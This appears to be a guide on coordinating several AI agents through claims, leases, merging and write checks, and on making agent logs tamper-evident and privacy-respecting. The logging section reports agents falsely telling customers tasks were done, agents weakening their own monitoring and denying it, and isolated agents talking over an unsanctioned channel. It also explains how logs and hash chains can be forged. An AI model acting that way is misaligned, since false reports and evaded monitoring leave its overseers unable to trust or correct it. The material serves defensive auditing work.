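Agents that choose their own work can use a shared board instead. An agent reads the board, picks a free task, writes its name next to it and starts. When it finishes, it marks the task as done.

Two agents can claim the same task if both read the board before either writes to it. Suppose Ruth's and Tomasz's agents both read the board at 09:40:00 and find the delivery-date task free. Ruth's agent writes its name at 09:40:01, and Tomasz's agent writes its own a second later. If the board keeps only the newest entry, Tomasz's agent now owns the task, but Ruth's agent is working on it too.

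Hunt and colleagues say their own board has this weakness whenever agents other than the planner assign tasks. An operation called compare-and-set fixes it by writing an agent's name in the owner field only if the field is still empty. The board checks and writes in one indivisible step, so the second agent gets an error and has to choose another task.

Ordinary tools can do the same job. In the UT Austin slides, each agent tries to create a folder named after the task, and the attempt fails if the folder already exists. Anthropic used Git for a project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that an agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second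 to pick another.

Chat messages are a poor substitute for a claim tool, because each agent has to notice and understand the other's message. Cho and Lee ran two trials in which pairs of agents announced their claims as free text. In one, both agents announced at once, neither noticed the clash, and the finished program passed no tests. All seven trials with a claim tool succeeded. Nine trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the cause of that failure is clear enough.

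### Why Cursor's locks failed

Cursor's first system also used claims, and it worked badly. All the agents shared one status file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that twenty agents got through about as much work as one to three, and that more prompting didn't help.

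If a task takes ten minutes and an agent must hold a single shared lock for four of them, the agents can complete at most 15 tasks an hour, however many are waiting. One agent alone completes six tasks an hour, so twenty agents can do at most 2.5 times the work of one. If the software held the lock for only a second, to record the agent's claim on the task, the limit would be too high to matter in practice.

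Anthropic's compiler project had a separate file for each task, so a claim on one task didn't block claims on the others. That may be why Carlini doesn't report the same trouble, although the two projects also used different models for different jobs. Either way, having the harness take and release locks is safer than relying on the model to do it.

Agents can also use many tokens while waiting for a claim. In a simulation by Hunt and colleagues, an agent that checked every 15 minutes whether a 24-hour job had finished used about 152,000 tokens, because it reread its growing history each time. An agent that stopped and let the board wake it used about 920, and using a plain script to wake the agent took about 210.

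Claims prevent duplicate work only if agents use the same name for the same task. Ruth's agent might have claimed "Friday delivery dates" while Tomasz's claimed the same task by its ticket number, and even a perfectly reliable board would have accepted both.

### When an agent stalls

If an agent crashes while holding a claim, the task can stay blocked forever. On the Agent Board, a crashed worker's task stays "in progress" and the agent that requested it keeps waiting. A lease avoids this because the claim expires after a set time unless the agent renews it. But a lease can also expire while a slow agent is still working.

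Suppose two Oakmoor agents can update the shipping price list, and each lease lasts ten minutes:

| Time | What happens | Lease number |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Agent A takes the lease and reads the price list | 33 |
| 09:04 | A stalls while waiting for its model supplier | 33 |
| 09:10 | A's lease expires | – |
| 09:11 | Agent B takes the lease and reads the price list | 34 |
| 09:15 | B saves the corrected list | 34 |
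| 09:20 | A wakes and tries to save a list based on the 09:00 version | 33 |

Without further protection, A's save overwrites B's corrections. Checking the lease just before saving does not reliably prevent this, because A might stall again between the check and the save.

The last column shows the solution. The lease service issues a higher number, often called a fencing token, with every new lease, and an agent must attach its number to each write. The price list's storage system records the highest number it has received, so at 09:20 it rejects A's version because 33 is lower than 34.

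This method could still fail if A woke at 09:13, before B had saved anything. If the storage system had not yet received the number 34, it would accept A's write, and B would then overwrite that write with a list based on what it read at 09:11. To prevent this, B should register its number with the storage system before it reads the list, or the storage system should check the current number with the lease service.

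Google's Chubby lock service, which Mike Burrows described in 2006, uses the same idea. Its lock number rises each time a client takes a free lock, and a server can refuse a request that carries an old number. Cho and Lee point out that Chubby's locks are only advisory, so a client can ignore them. The data is protected only if the server checks the number.

This check works only in systems that compare lease numbers. Oakmoor's email provider will not do this before sending a message, so the company would have to put its own program in front of the provider to make the comparison. Oakmoor would also still have paid for A's wasted run.

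A short lease frees a crashed agent's task quickly but may expire during a long test or model request. A harness can avoid this by renewing the lease in the background, but it would then also renew the lease of an agent stuck in a loop. A limit on the total time per task stops those renewals.

### A record of finished work

A lease stops two agents from doing one task at the same time, but it doesn't stop another agent from repeating the task after the lease ends. Sarkar tested how much this matters in June 2026 using grite, a system Sarkar built that keeps agents' leases and task records inside Git. In the largest test, 32 simulated agents repeatedly picked tasks from a fixed pool:

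| | No coordination | Leases only | Leases and a shared record of finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed work that was duplicate | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Distinct tasks completed per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |
| Conflicting edits | 410 | 138 | 48 |

These figures imply that the agents completed about 10.6 tasks per round with no coordination, 10.7 with leases and 8 with both. The full system therefore completed fewer tasks, but all of them were new.

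Leases alone looked worse in a separate test with heavier competition for tasks. Agents repeated finished tasks 180 times with leases and 36 times with no coordination. These are counts, not shares of the work done, so they don't necessarily contradict the first test. But they suggest that a company shouldn't expect much from leases without a record of finished tasks.

The agents in these tests were simple programs, not language models. They chose from an abstract list of tasks and always followed the rules. An agent that always takes a lease, checks the record and skips finished tasks can hardly produce a duplicate, so the 0% result confirms that the rules are sound but can't be used to predict what real agents would achieve. Sarkar has not yet measured what happens when agents ignore a lease. Real agents may also read an out-of-date record, as happened in CORAL.

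The record of finished tasks must also be accurate. Hunt and colleagues checked 16 tasks that agents on their board had handed to other agents. Three had failed, but the board listed them as done because the system marked a task done whenever the worker stopped, whatever the reason. Agents that skip finished tasks would have left these three undone. As with scheduled jobs, the remedy is to check for the expected result.

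Mao and colleagues provide some evidence from real models. In their system, DeLM, only one agent can claim each task, and agents publish what they learn and can see which others are still running. On the ten long tasks, a pair of agents using GPT-6 Astra succeeded 85% of the time, took 17 minutes and cost $13.65. A single Codex agent using the same model succeeded 72% of the time, took 27 minutes and cost $9.01.

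When the researchers hid who was working on what, the pair took about 15% longer than the single agent, and about 22% longer with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents tended to claim overlapping work and discover the overlap only after both had spent time on it. Removing other parts of the system also erased most or all of the speed advantage, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from visible claims. The researchers chose tasks on which Codex with GPT-6 Astra had been slow, which may exaggerate the speed advantage for that model.

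### Separate copies, merged later

Most coding agents can work in their own copy of the files:

1. The agent copies the current version of the project.
2. It makes and tests its changes there.
3. It fetches whatever other agents have added in the meantime and merges it with its own work.
4. It resolves any conflicts, runs the tests again and submits the result.

No agent can overwrite another's unfinished work, and nobody waits for a lock. The cost comes at the end, in steps 3 and 4.

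Git can find textual conflicts quickly. In logs that Subramanian and colleagues examined, it took a median of 0.02 seconds to test whether two changes would merge. At that speed, a company with 20 open changes could test all 190 pairs in about four seconds. The researchers had built models to predict conflicts, but they recommend testing every pair when the test is this fast.

Resolving conflicts is harder. In a pilot study, Subramanian and colleagues compared simple ways of resolving about 1,500 conflicting passages with what the projects eventually did. Keeping the later version matched the project's solution half the time. For 24% of the passages, the solution was neither version nor both together, so somebody had to write something new.

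Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent in the compiler project but that the agents could usually resolve them. It was harder to keep new features from breaking old ones, which often happened even when the code merged. Carlini added automatic tests that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. Such tests are also the best protection against semantic conflicts, provided they run on the combined code and not just on each agent's copy.

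When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, one small error could hold up the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once. Cursor then accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommended a final clean-up before release. It also removed an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, because hundreds of agents were waiting for it. These choices may suit an experimental browser, but they would be unsuitable for a live payment system.

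Separate copies don't help when every agent is solving the same problem. Near the end of Anthropic's project, all 16 agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handle the rest. The agents then ran into different bugs. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether 16 agents were better value than four.

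A company can also avoid overlaps by delaying some of the work. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 projects under different schedules:

| Schedule | Overlaps avoided (median) | Extra time to finish everything (median) |
|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 100% | 167% |
| Delay only changes that seem likely to overlap | 92% | 65% |
| Delay with perfect knowledge of which files each change will touch | 100% | 33% |

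An overlap here means two open changes touch the same file, which is often harmless. Each change also took as long in the replay as it had in reality, but real agents might work differently if they had to wait. Even so, delaying everything seems to take too much time, given that Git can detect conflicts in a fraction of a second.

### Automatic merging of simultaneous edits

Some shared documents merge edits as people type. One way to do this is with a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, a way of storing data so that separate copies can always be combined. For text, it works roughly like this:

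1. The software gives every character a permanent identifier.
2. An insertion names the characters it goes between, so it still makes sense after other edits have moved the text.
3. A deletion marks a character as removed but keeps its identifier.
4. If two agents insert text at the same place, a fixed rule decides which comes first.

Any two copies that have received the same edits end up identical, even if the edits arrived in a different order. No agent needs a lock or a central server.

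Merged copies can be identical and still be wrong. Suppose a page says "Returns accepted within 30 days", and one agent changes 30 to 60 while another changes it to 45. Both delete the old number and insert a new one. Because the software is designed to keep every edit, the merged page might say "6045 days". Cho and Lee give a similar example from programming, in which two incompatible versions of a function are both kept and the code no longer compiles.

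Automatic merging works better for some kinds of data than others. If two agents each add a label to a ticket, grite keeps both labels, whereas a system that saves the whole ticket as one file would lose one. If both agents change the title, grite displays only the later title and keeps the earlier one in the log.

Cho and Lee cite an earlier system, CodeCRDT, in which agents coordinated only by watching the shared text. Depending on the task, it was between 21% faster and 39% slower than working in sequence, and 5–10% of its results contained semantic conflicts.

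### Testing the methods on real models

Cho and Lee's AgentRoom, published in August 2026, combines automatic merging with claims. Its agents work in one shared folder, can claim files through a tool that rejects a second claim, and can post messages. The main test asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files in ten minutes:

| Arrangement | Quality (0 to 1) | Working features, out of ten |
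|---|---|---|
| One agent designs, then others build, in sequence | 0.333 | 1.46 |
| Two agents in separate folders, with no coordination | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents in a shared folder | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| Two agents in a shared folder, told to cooperate | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| Two agents with the full AgentRoom | 0.669 | 5.06 |

AgentRoom scored well above both the uncoordinated pair and the single agent, but the scoring has several weaknesses. The judge was another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 35% of the score for covering the requirements, 30% for signs of correctness, 20% for code quality and 15% for tests. It read at most 4 KB of each file and 30 KB of the whole project, and it didn't run the code. It was told whether the tests passed, but the agents had written most of those tests. When Cho and Lee gave some of the runs to a GPT-5.4 judge, it scored them about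 0.15 lower but ranked them in much the same order.

The last column is more reliable because it comes from running the programs, and its results differ slightly from the others. Two agents in a plain shared folder produced almost as many working features as two agents with the full AgentRoom. By that measure, most of the benefit came from sharing a folder rather than from claims. Cho and Lee conclude that explicit coordination matters most, but acknowledge that the gain from adding the claim and message tools is too uncertain to measure with so few runs. The quality scores are based on 6 to 32 runs for each arrangement.

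Some of the comparisons are also less fair than others. A pair of agents used about twice as much computing time as the single agent. The uncoordinated pair also lost work to the crude merging described earlier, whereas Git would have reported a conflict. Its 0.456 result is therefore evidence against careless merging rather than against using separate copies.

Some of AgentRoom's advantage came from agents giving up less often, which had little to do with conflicts. Across four tasks and three models, single agents wrote one file and gave up in 31% of runs, compared with 5% of runs with a pair in AgentRoom.

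In Cho and Lee's study, quality fell from 0.669 with two agents to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four, although three agents passed the most tests. Cho and Lee don't know why. Mao and colleagues also found a small drop in success from two agents to four on the ten tasks described earlier, but four did better than two when agents had two hours to rebuild a large program. The best number of agents probably depends on how many separate parts the job has.

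### Checks before a write

Another approach lets agents work freely but checks each change before it takes effect. The simplest version works like this:

1. The agent reads a file and records a hash of its text.
2. When it wants to save, it sends the change along with the hash.
3. The storage system computes the hash of the current file. If the two match, it saves the change. If not, somebody has altered the file, so it refuses and the agent has to read the file again.

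This applies compare-and-set to a whole file. Cursor tried a form of it after its locks failed. Lin calls it simpler and more robust, though it didn't stop agents from avoiding difficult work.

Agents may have to repeat work with this method. Suppose a change takes 30 minutes and there is a 20% chance that someone alters the file in that time. If the agent starts again after each refusal, the change takes 37.5 minutes on average. At a 50% chance, it takes an hour. The method therefore suits files that agents change quickly or rarely.

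Huang (2026), in *ATM*, describes a more selective check. Before writing, an agent declares which parts of the code it will change and which parts it relies on. A program called the broker compares this with the other agents' plans:

| What the broker finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both agents want to change the same function | It blocks the direct write but keeps the proposal |
| Both need the same shared resource, such as a generated file | It blocks one or makes it wait |
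| One agent changes something the other relies on | They go one after the other |
| They change separate parts of one file | Software combines the changes |
| They change unrelated files | Both go ahead |

Only a separate program writes to the shared files. Before making an agent's edit, it checks that the file has not changed since the agent read it.

The third row makes this different from an ordinary merge. If Ruth's and Deniz's agents had been working at the same time, the broker could have detected that Ruth's code relied on the delivery estimate Deniz wanted to change. It could then have made Deniz's agent wait and start from Ruth's version. But this works only if someone has declared the link between the two pieces of code, and Deniz's agent would still have to update Ruth's code correctly.

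Setup takes work because each programming language needs its own component to identify the parts of a file and their links for the broker. Huang has built these components for TypeScript and Python. The system covers only agents that share one set of files, not those that work in separate copies or through pull requests. Huang tested it on 20 designed scenarios and a few archived cases from real projects, and says the results show the method is feasible, not that it beats the alternatives.

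### Advisory or enforced?

People often call a claim "enforced" without saying what the software enforces. It may prevent two agents from holding one claim, or it may prevent an agent from writing without a claim. Many systems do only the first:

| System | Can two agents hold the same claim? | Can an agent write without a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Board | Yes, unless all agents leave assignment to the planner | Yes |
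| Anthropic's compiler project | No | Yes |
| AgentRoom | No | Yes |
| Lease with a number that the storage system checks | No | No, if every write goes through that system |

In AgentRoom, claims are only advisory. In 65 runs of the ledger task, an average of 11% of the changed files had no claim from any agent. Runs with at least one unclaimed change scored 0.67, while the others scored 0.58. This doesn't prove that breaking the rules helps, but some of these changes were clearly useful. A strict lock would have prevented one in which an agent corrected a single line in a teammate's file because the error was blocking everyone's tests.

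So advisory claims can be reasonable where mistakes are easy to undo, as with code in Git. They are much harder to justify for a refund or an email to a customer. The program that sends the money or the message should reject the request unless the agent holds a current claim, and it should reject a second refund for the same order no matter who requests it.

### Matching the method to the work

| Kind of work | Suitable method |
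|---|---|
| One large job with separable parts | A planner, with each worker in its own copy |
| A queue of similar tasks, such as support tickets | Exclusive claims with leases, and a record of finished tasks |
| Code changes requested by different people | Separate copies, with trial merges and tests of the combined code |
| Labels, comments and shared notes | Automatic merging |
| A price list or settings file that many agents edit briefly | A check before each write |
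| Payments and messages to customers | Enforced claims, and a service that refuses repeats |
| One problem that nobody can divide | One agent |

Most companies will need more than one of these methods. Oakmoor's engineers already use separate copies through Git, so the first method they add should be having agents claim each ticket. Their ticket system probably has an owner field, and a small program could block an agent from starting on a ticket that already has an owner.

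That would not have been enough on the morning of the delivery-date fault, because Ruth never opened a ticket. Her harness would also have had to require a ticket and search for open ones about the same problem before creating it. The support agent had filed its ticket overnight, so a search for "delivery date" at 09:15 would probably have found it, and Ruth could have claimed it 25 minutes before Tomasz looked.

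## Can the records be trusted, and who may read them?

Claims and records of finished work prevent duplication only if they are accurate. The Agent Board sometimes listed failed tasks as done, and logs can be wrong too. Before relying on a record, an organisation needs to know who wrote it and who could have changed it since. It must also decide who may read the record, because a log detailed enough to explain a failure contains a lot about staff and customers.

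### What an agent says and what it did

Suppose Oakmoor's support agent tells a customer that it has refunded $80. Three records bear on whether it did:

| Record | Who writes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | The model | The agent told the customer about a refund |
| The tool call in the log | The harness | The agent requested a refund of $80, and the payment system accepted the request |
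| The payment company's statement | The payment company | $80 left Oakmoor's account |

The message is the weakest evidence, because a model can write it whether or not the refund took place. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook, although its tool call contained no attachment. Another agent, while booking flights, twice described a web page without looking at it, and then told the user that the booking was complete when it wasn't. The agent had already put both flights in the user's calendar as "confirmed", so anyone who checked the calendar would have found what looked like independent support for the claim.

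*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for such claims in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents built on eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those (36%) they told the customer that the task was done. These false claims occurred in about 6% of all the conversations. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model, and newer models may do better. Software identified the false claims by searching for phrases such as "all set", and people who checked 200 of its labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

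Asking another model to read the transcript was a poor check. Staff who reviewed the 10% of conversations that the best of five model judges rated most suspicious would have caught 13% of the false claims. A much simpler program, trained on word patterns in labelled conversations, would have led them to 72%, though half of its warnings would have been false alarms. According to Advani, the judges tended to treat confident wording as a sign of success. For something as important as a refund, it is better to check the payment system.

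### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The harness's log is better evidence than the agent's message, provided the agent can't edit the log. Ge found that in a March 2026 version of OpenClaw, the log sat in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries. An agent could also delete old logs by accident, for example if someone told it to free up disk space.

A safer arrangement has three parts:

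1. The harness sends each entry to a log service on another machine as soon as the event happens.
2. The harness's credentials allow it to add entries but not to change or delete them. An agent that got hold of these credentials could add false entries, but it couldn't remove true ones.
3. People who don't run the agent manage the log service.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. To correct an entry, someone adds a new one that refers to it. Brady's Springdrift stores its agent's memory this way and works out the current state by replaying the entries in order. An investigator can therefore trace any fact back to the moment the agent recorded it.

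Springdrift's software follows this rule in normal operation, but anyone with disk access could edit a file. For live systems, Ge suggests write-once storage, which enforces the rule by blocking changes to a file, or its deletion, before a set date.

### Three linked entries

Hashes make changes to a log easier to detect. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry before it as well as on its own contents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, computes each hash from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its contents. Here are three entries for Oakmoor's support agent, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters:

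| Number | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, read order 5512 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14:03, refunded $80 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 14:04, emailed the customer | 7be2 | 19d5 |

Suppose someone changes $80 to $8. A checking program recalculates the hash of entry 2, gets c903 instead of 7be2 and reports a break. If the person also changes the stored hash to c903, it no longer matches the "previous hash" in entry 3. Updating that value to match changes the hash of entry 3 as well.

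Someone who can rewrite the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every hash from there to the end, and the chain will still pass the check. Deleting entry 3 would also go unnoticed, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. To detect either change, the company has to copy the latest hash, 19d5, to a place that the people running the log can't alter, such as an auditor's system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that if an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

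A digital signature shows who vouched for the log. The log service signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The private key has to stay off the agent's machine, or the agent could sign a forged log.

Oakmoor can use the outside copy to prove that nobody has altered the three entries since it was made, but not that the agent refunded $80, or that the agent didn't also refund another customer at 14:05.

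### False and missing entries

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's harness write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs, the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check all 28 times because the entries were false before the harness computed any hashes.

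Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, prompts it for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps occurred in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

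Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. The researchers made one small change to each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records it flagged | Unaltered records it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Keeping a second record outside the harness did work. Dai and colleagues used their own ledger to record what passed between the harness and the model and what the harness did on the computer. They then checked the harness's log against the ledger for missing events, which appeared only in the ledger, and invented ones, which appeared only in the log. In a test whose rules they fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

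The tests used coding runs of at most seven minutes in a research environment, so a large company should expect more mismatches to sort out. Still, most companies have little to compare their logs with. In all 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined, the only record came from the agent's own software.

A gateway can act as the second writer for model requests, and a mail server or payment company can do the same for actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for March has a valid signature and hash chain, and it lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own mail account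 would at least rule out the last explanation.

For one of the other emails, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window. But the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, and that server's complete log contains none for this email, which disproves the claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email at the gateway with a permission and show that the agent could not send email without going through the gateway.

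Even a second record covers only the routes someone thought to watch. OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring and that one had denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The program that compares an agent's log with the gateway's count of requests should therefore run where the agent can't change it.

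### What the records reveal about people

A complete log of Oakmoor's support agent would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that recorded prompts and replies are likely to contain personal data. An engineer's agent might open a settings file to find a fault. The log would then contain the database password from that file, and everyone who could read the log would have it.

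The log also shows in detail how Ruth works, including when she starts, what she has to ask about, how often she tries again and what she types when she is annoyed. A log without the text reveals less, but even a billing record can show when she was away. In the earlier pricing example, a ten-minute break raised the cost of her session. Some companies have already used token counts to rank staff on leaderboards.

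A company can limit what it records or how long it keeps it, but each choice makes some failures harder to explain:

| Approach | What the company keeps | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Record all content | Prompts, replies, tool results, times and token counts | Very little, but a leak would expose the most |
| Record only metadata | Times, models, token counts, tool names and errors | The wording of the plan that left out the courier, and the wrong column in the sales query |
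| Redact the content | Text without names, card numbers or passwords | Any removed detail that turns out to matter |
| Delete content early | Everything, but only for a short time | The content behind any fault that comes to light later |

Redaction works best before the text leaves the harness, because the log service then never receives the secret. Software can find card numbers fairly reliably because they have a fixed format, but is much more likely to miss a sentence that identifies a customer by describing a family illness. Redaction can break the link between entries about the same person. Replacing a name with the same label each time, such as "customer 17", preserves the link, but whoever holds the list of labels can still identify the customer.

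Oakmoor could reasonably start by keeping metadata for a year and redacted content for 30 days. When someone reports a fault, the company could keep the content of the runs involved until the investigation ends. The 30-day period is a judgement about how quickly faults come to light. If customers often complain about refunds after six weeks, that period is too short for the support agent.

An append-only log can still allow early deletion of an entry's contents. *aiAuthZ* stores the encrypted contents separately from the fields that the hash chain covers. After the retention period, it erases the contents and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies because it depends on a hash of the contents, not the contents themselves. If that hash was computed directly from a phone number, however, someone could recover the number by hashing every possible one until it matched.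 To prevent this, a system can add a random value before hashing and erase that value along with the contents.

Different people also need different parts of the log:

- Finance needs token use by team and ticket, but not prompts.
- Engineers need the content of their own agents' runs, and of a colleague's run when they are investigating a shared fault.
- The security team may need to open any run, but should record a reason each time.
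- Managers rarely need to read an individual's prompts, and shouldn't have routine access to them.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts its contents by default and lets its operator reveal one event at a time. With such a log, someone investigating the courier fault could read the faulty plan without seeing the rest of Ruth's day. The log service should also record who opened what, in a log that those readers can't edit.

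A second record worsens the privacy problem if it is another full copy of every conversation. Zhao recommends storing only the fields needed to check the claim. For the emails, these would be the recipient, the time, the sending account and a hash of the attachment.

### Telling employees about monitoring

Laws on monitoring staff vary widely and can apply to a company that never set out to monitor anyone. New York State's Civil Rights Law requires private employers that monitor employees' email, internet use or other electronic communications to give new employees written notice, which they must acknowledge, and to post the notice where employees can see it. A gateway that stores engineers' prompts would probably count as monitoring. The law exempts some processes that manage the volume of traffic or protect computer systems, but only if they don't target an individual. It doesn't limit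 what an employer may read after giving notice.

Germany gives employees more say. Under its Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technical systems designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to systems capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use them that way, so it would probably cover an agent log that names the engineer behind each run. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This right exists only where employees have elected a works council, but EU data protection law applies either way. It requires a company to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, collect only what is needed for that purpose and keep the data no longer than necessary.

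A company could reasonably promise staff that it will use agent logs to investigate faults, protect its systems and assign costs, but not to rate individuals. The promise is more convincing if managers can't read the prompts. This restriction may also make the logs more accurate, since people who expect their boss to read their prompts have a reason to use a personal account.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

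The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A provider is a company that develops such a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
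| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Six months is the minimum, but the right period may be longer, depending on the system's purpose, and other EU or national law can set a different one. The company has to keep only the logs it controls, so if a supplier hosts an agent and gives the customer no access to its logs, keeping them is mainly the supplier's job. These terms are from the 2024 Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024). An amendment has since changed many other provisions, so a company with a high-risk system should check the current wording. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes.

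Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields to record. Zhao points out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A company could therefore comply with a log that only its own software writes.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new starting dates:

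- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment. A system in use before its date is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

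Most office and coding agents fall outside these duties because of what people use them for. Annex III does not cover Oakmoor's coding agents, its sales report or its answers about deliveries. An assistant also does not become high-risk just because it is part of a regulated product. According to the amendment's preamble, a system that only assists users, automates work or adds convenience does not perform a safety function.

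An agent can become high-risk if its job changes. The duties don't normally apply to an agent that summarises meetings, but they normally would if it were used to rank job applicants. The Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output or are affected by it. Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If Oakmoor opened an office in Germany and used an AI system to rate the engineers there from their agent logs, it would have to tell them first and keep that system's own logs for at least six months.
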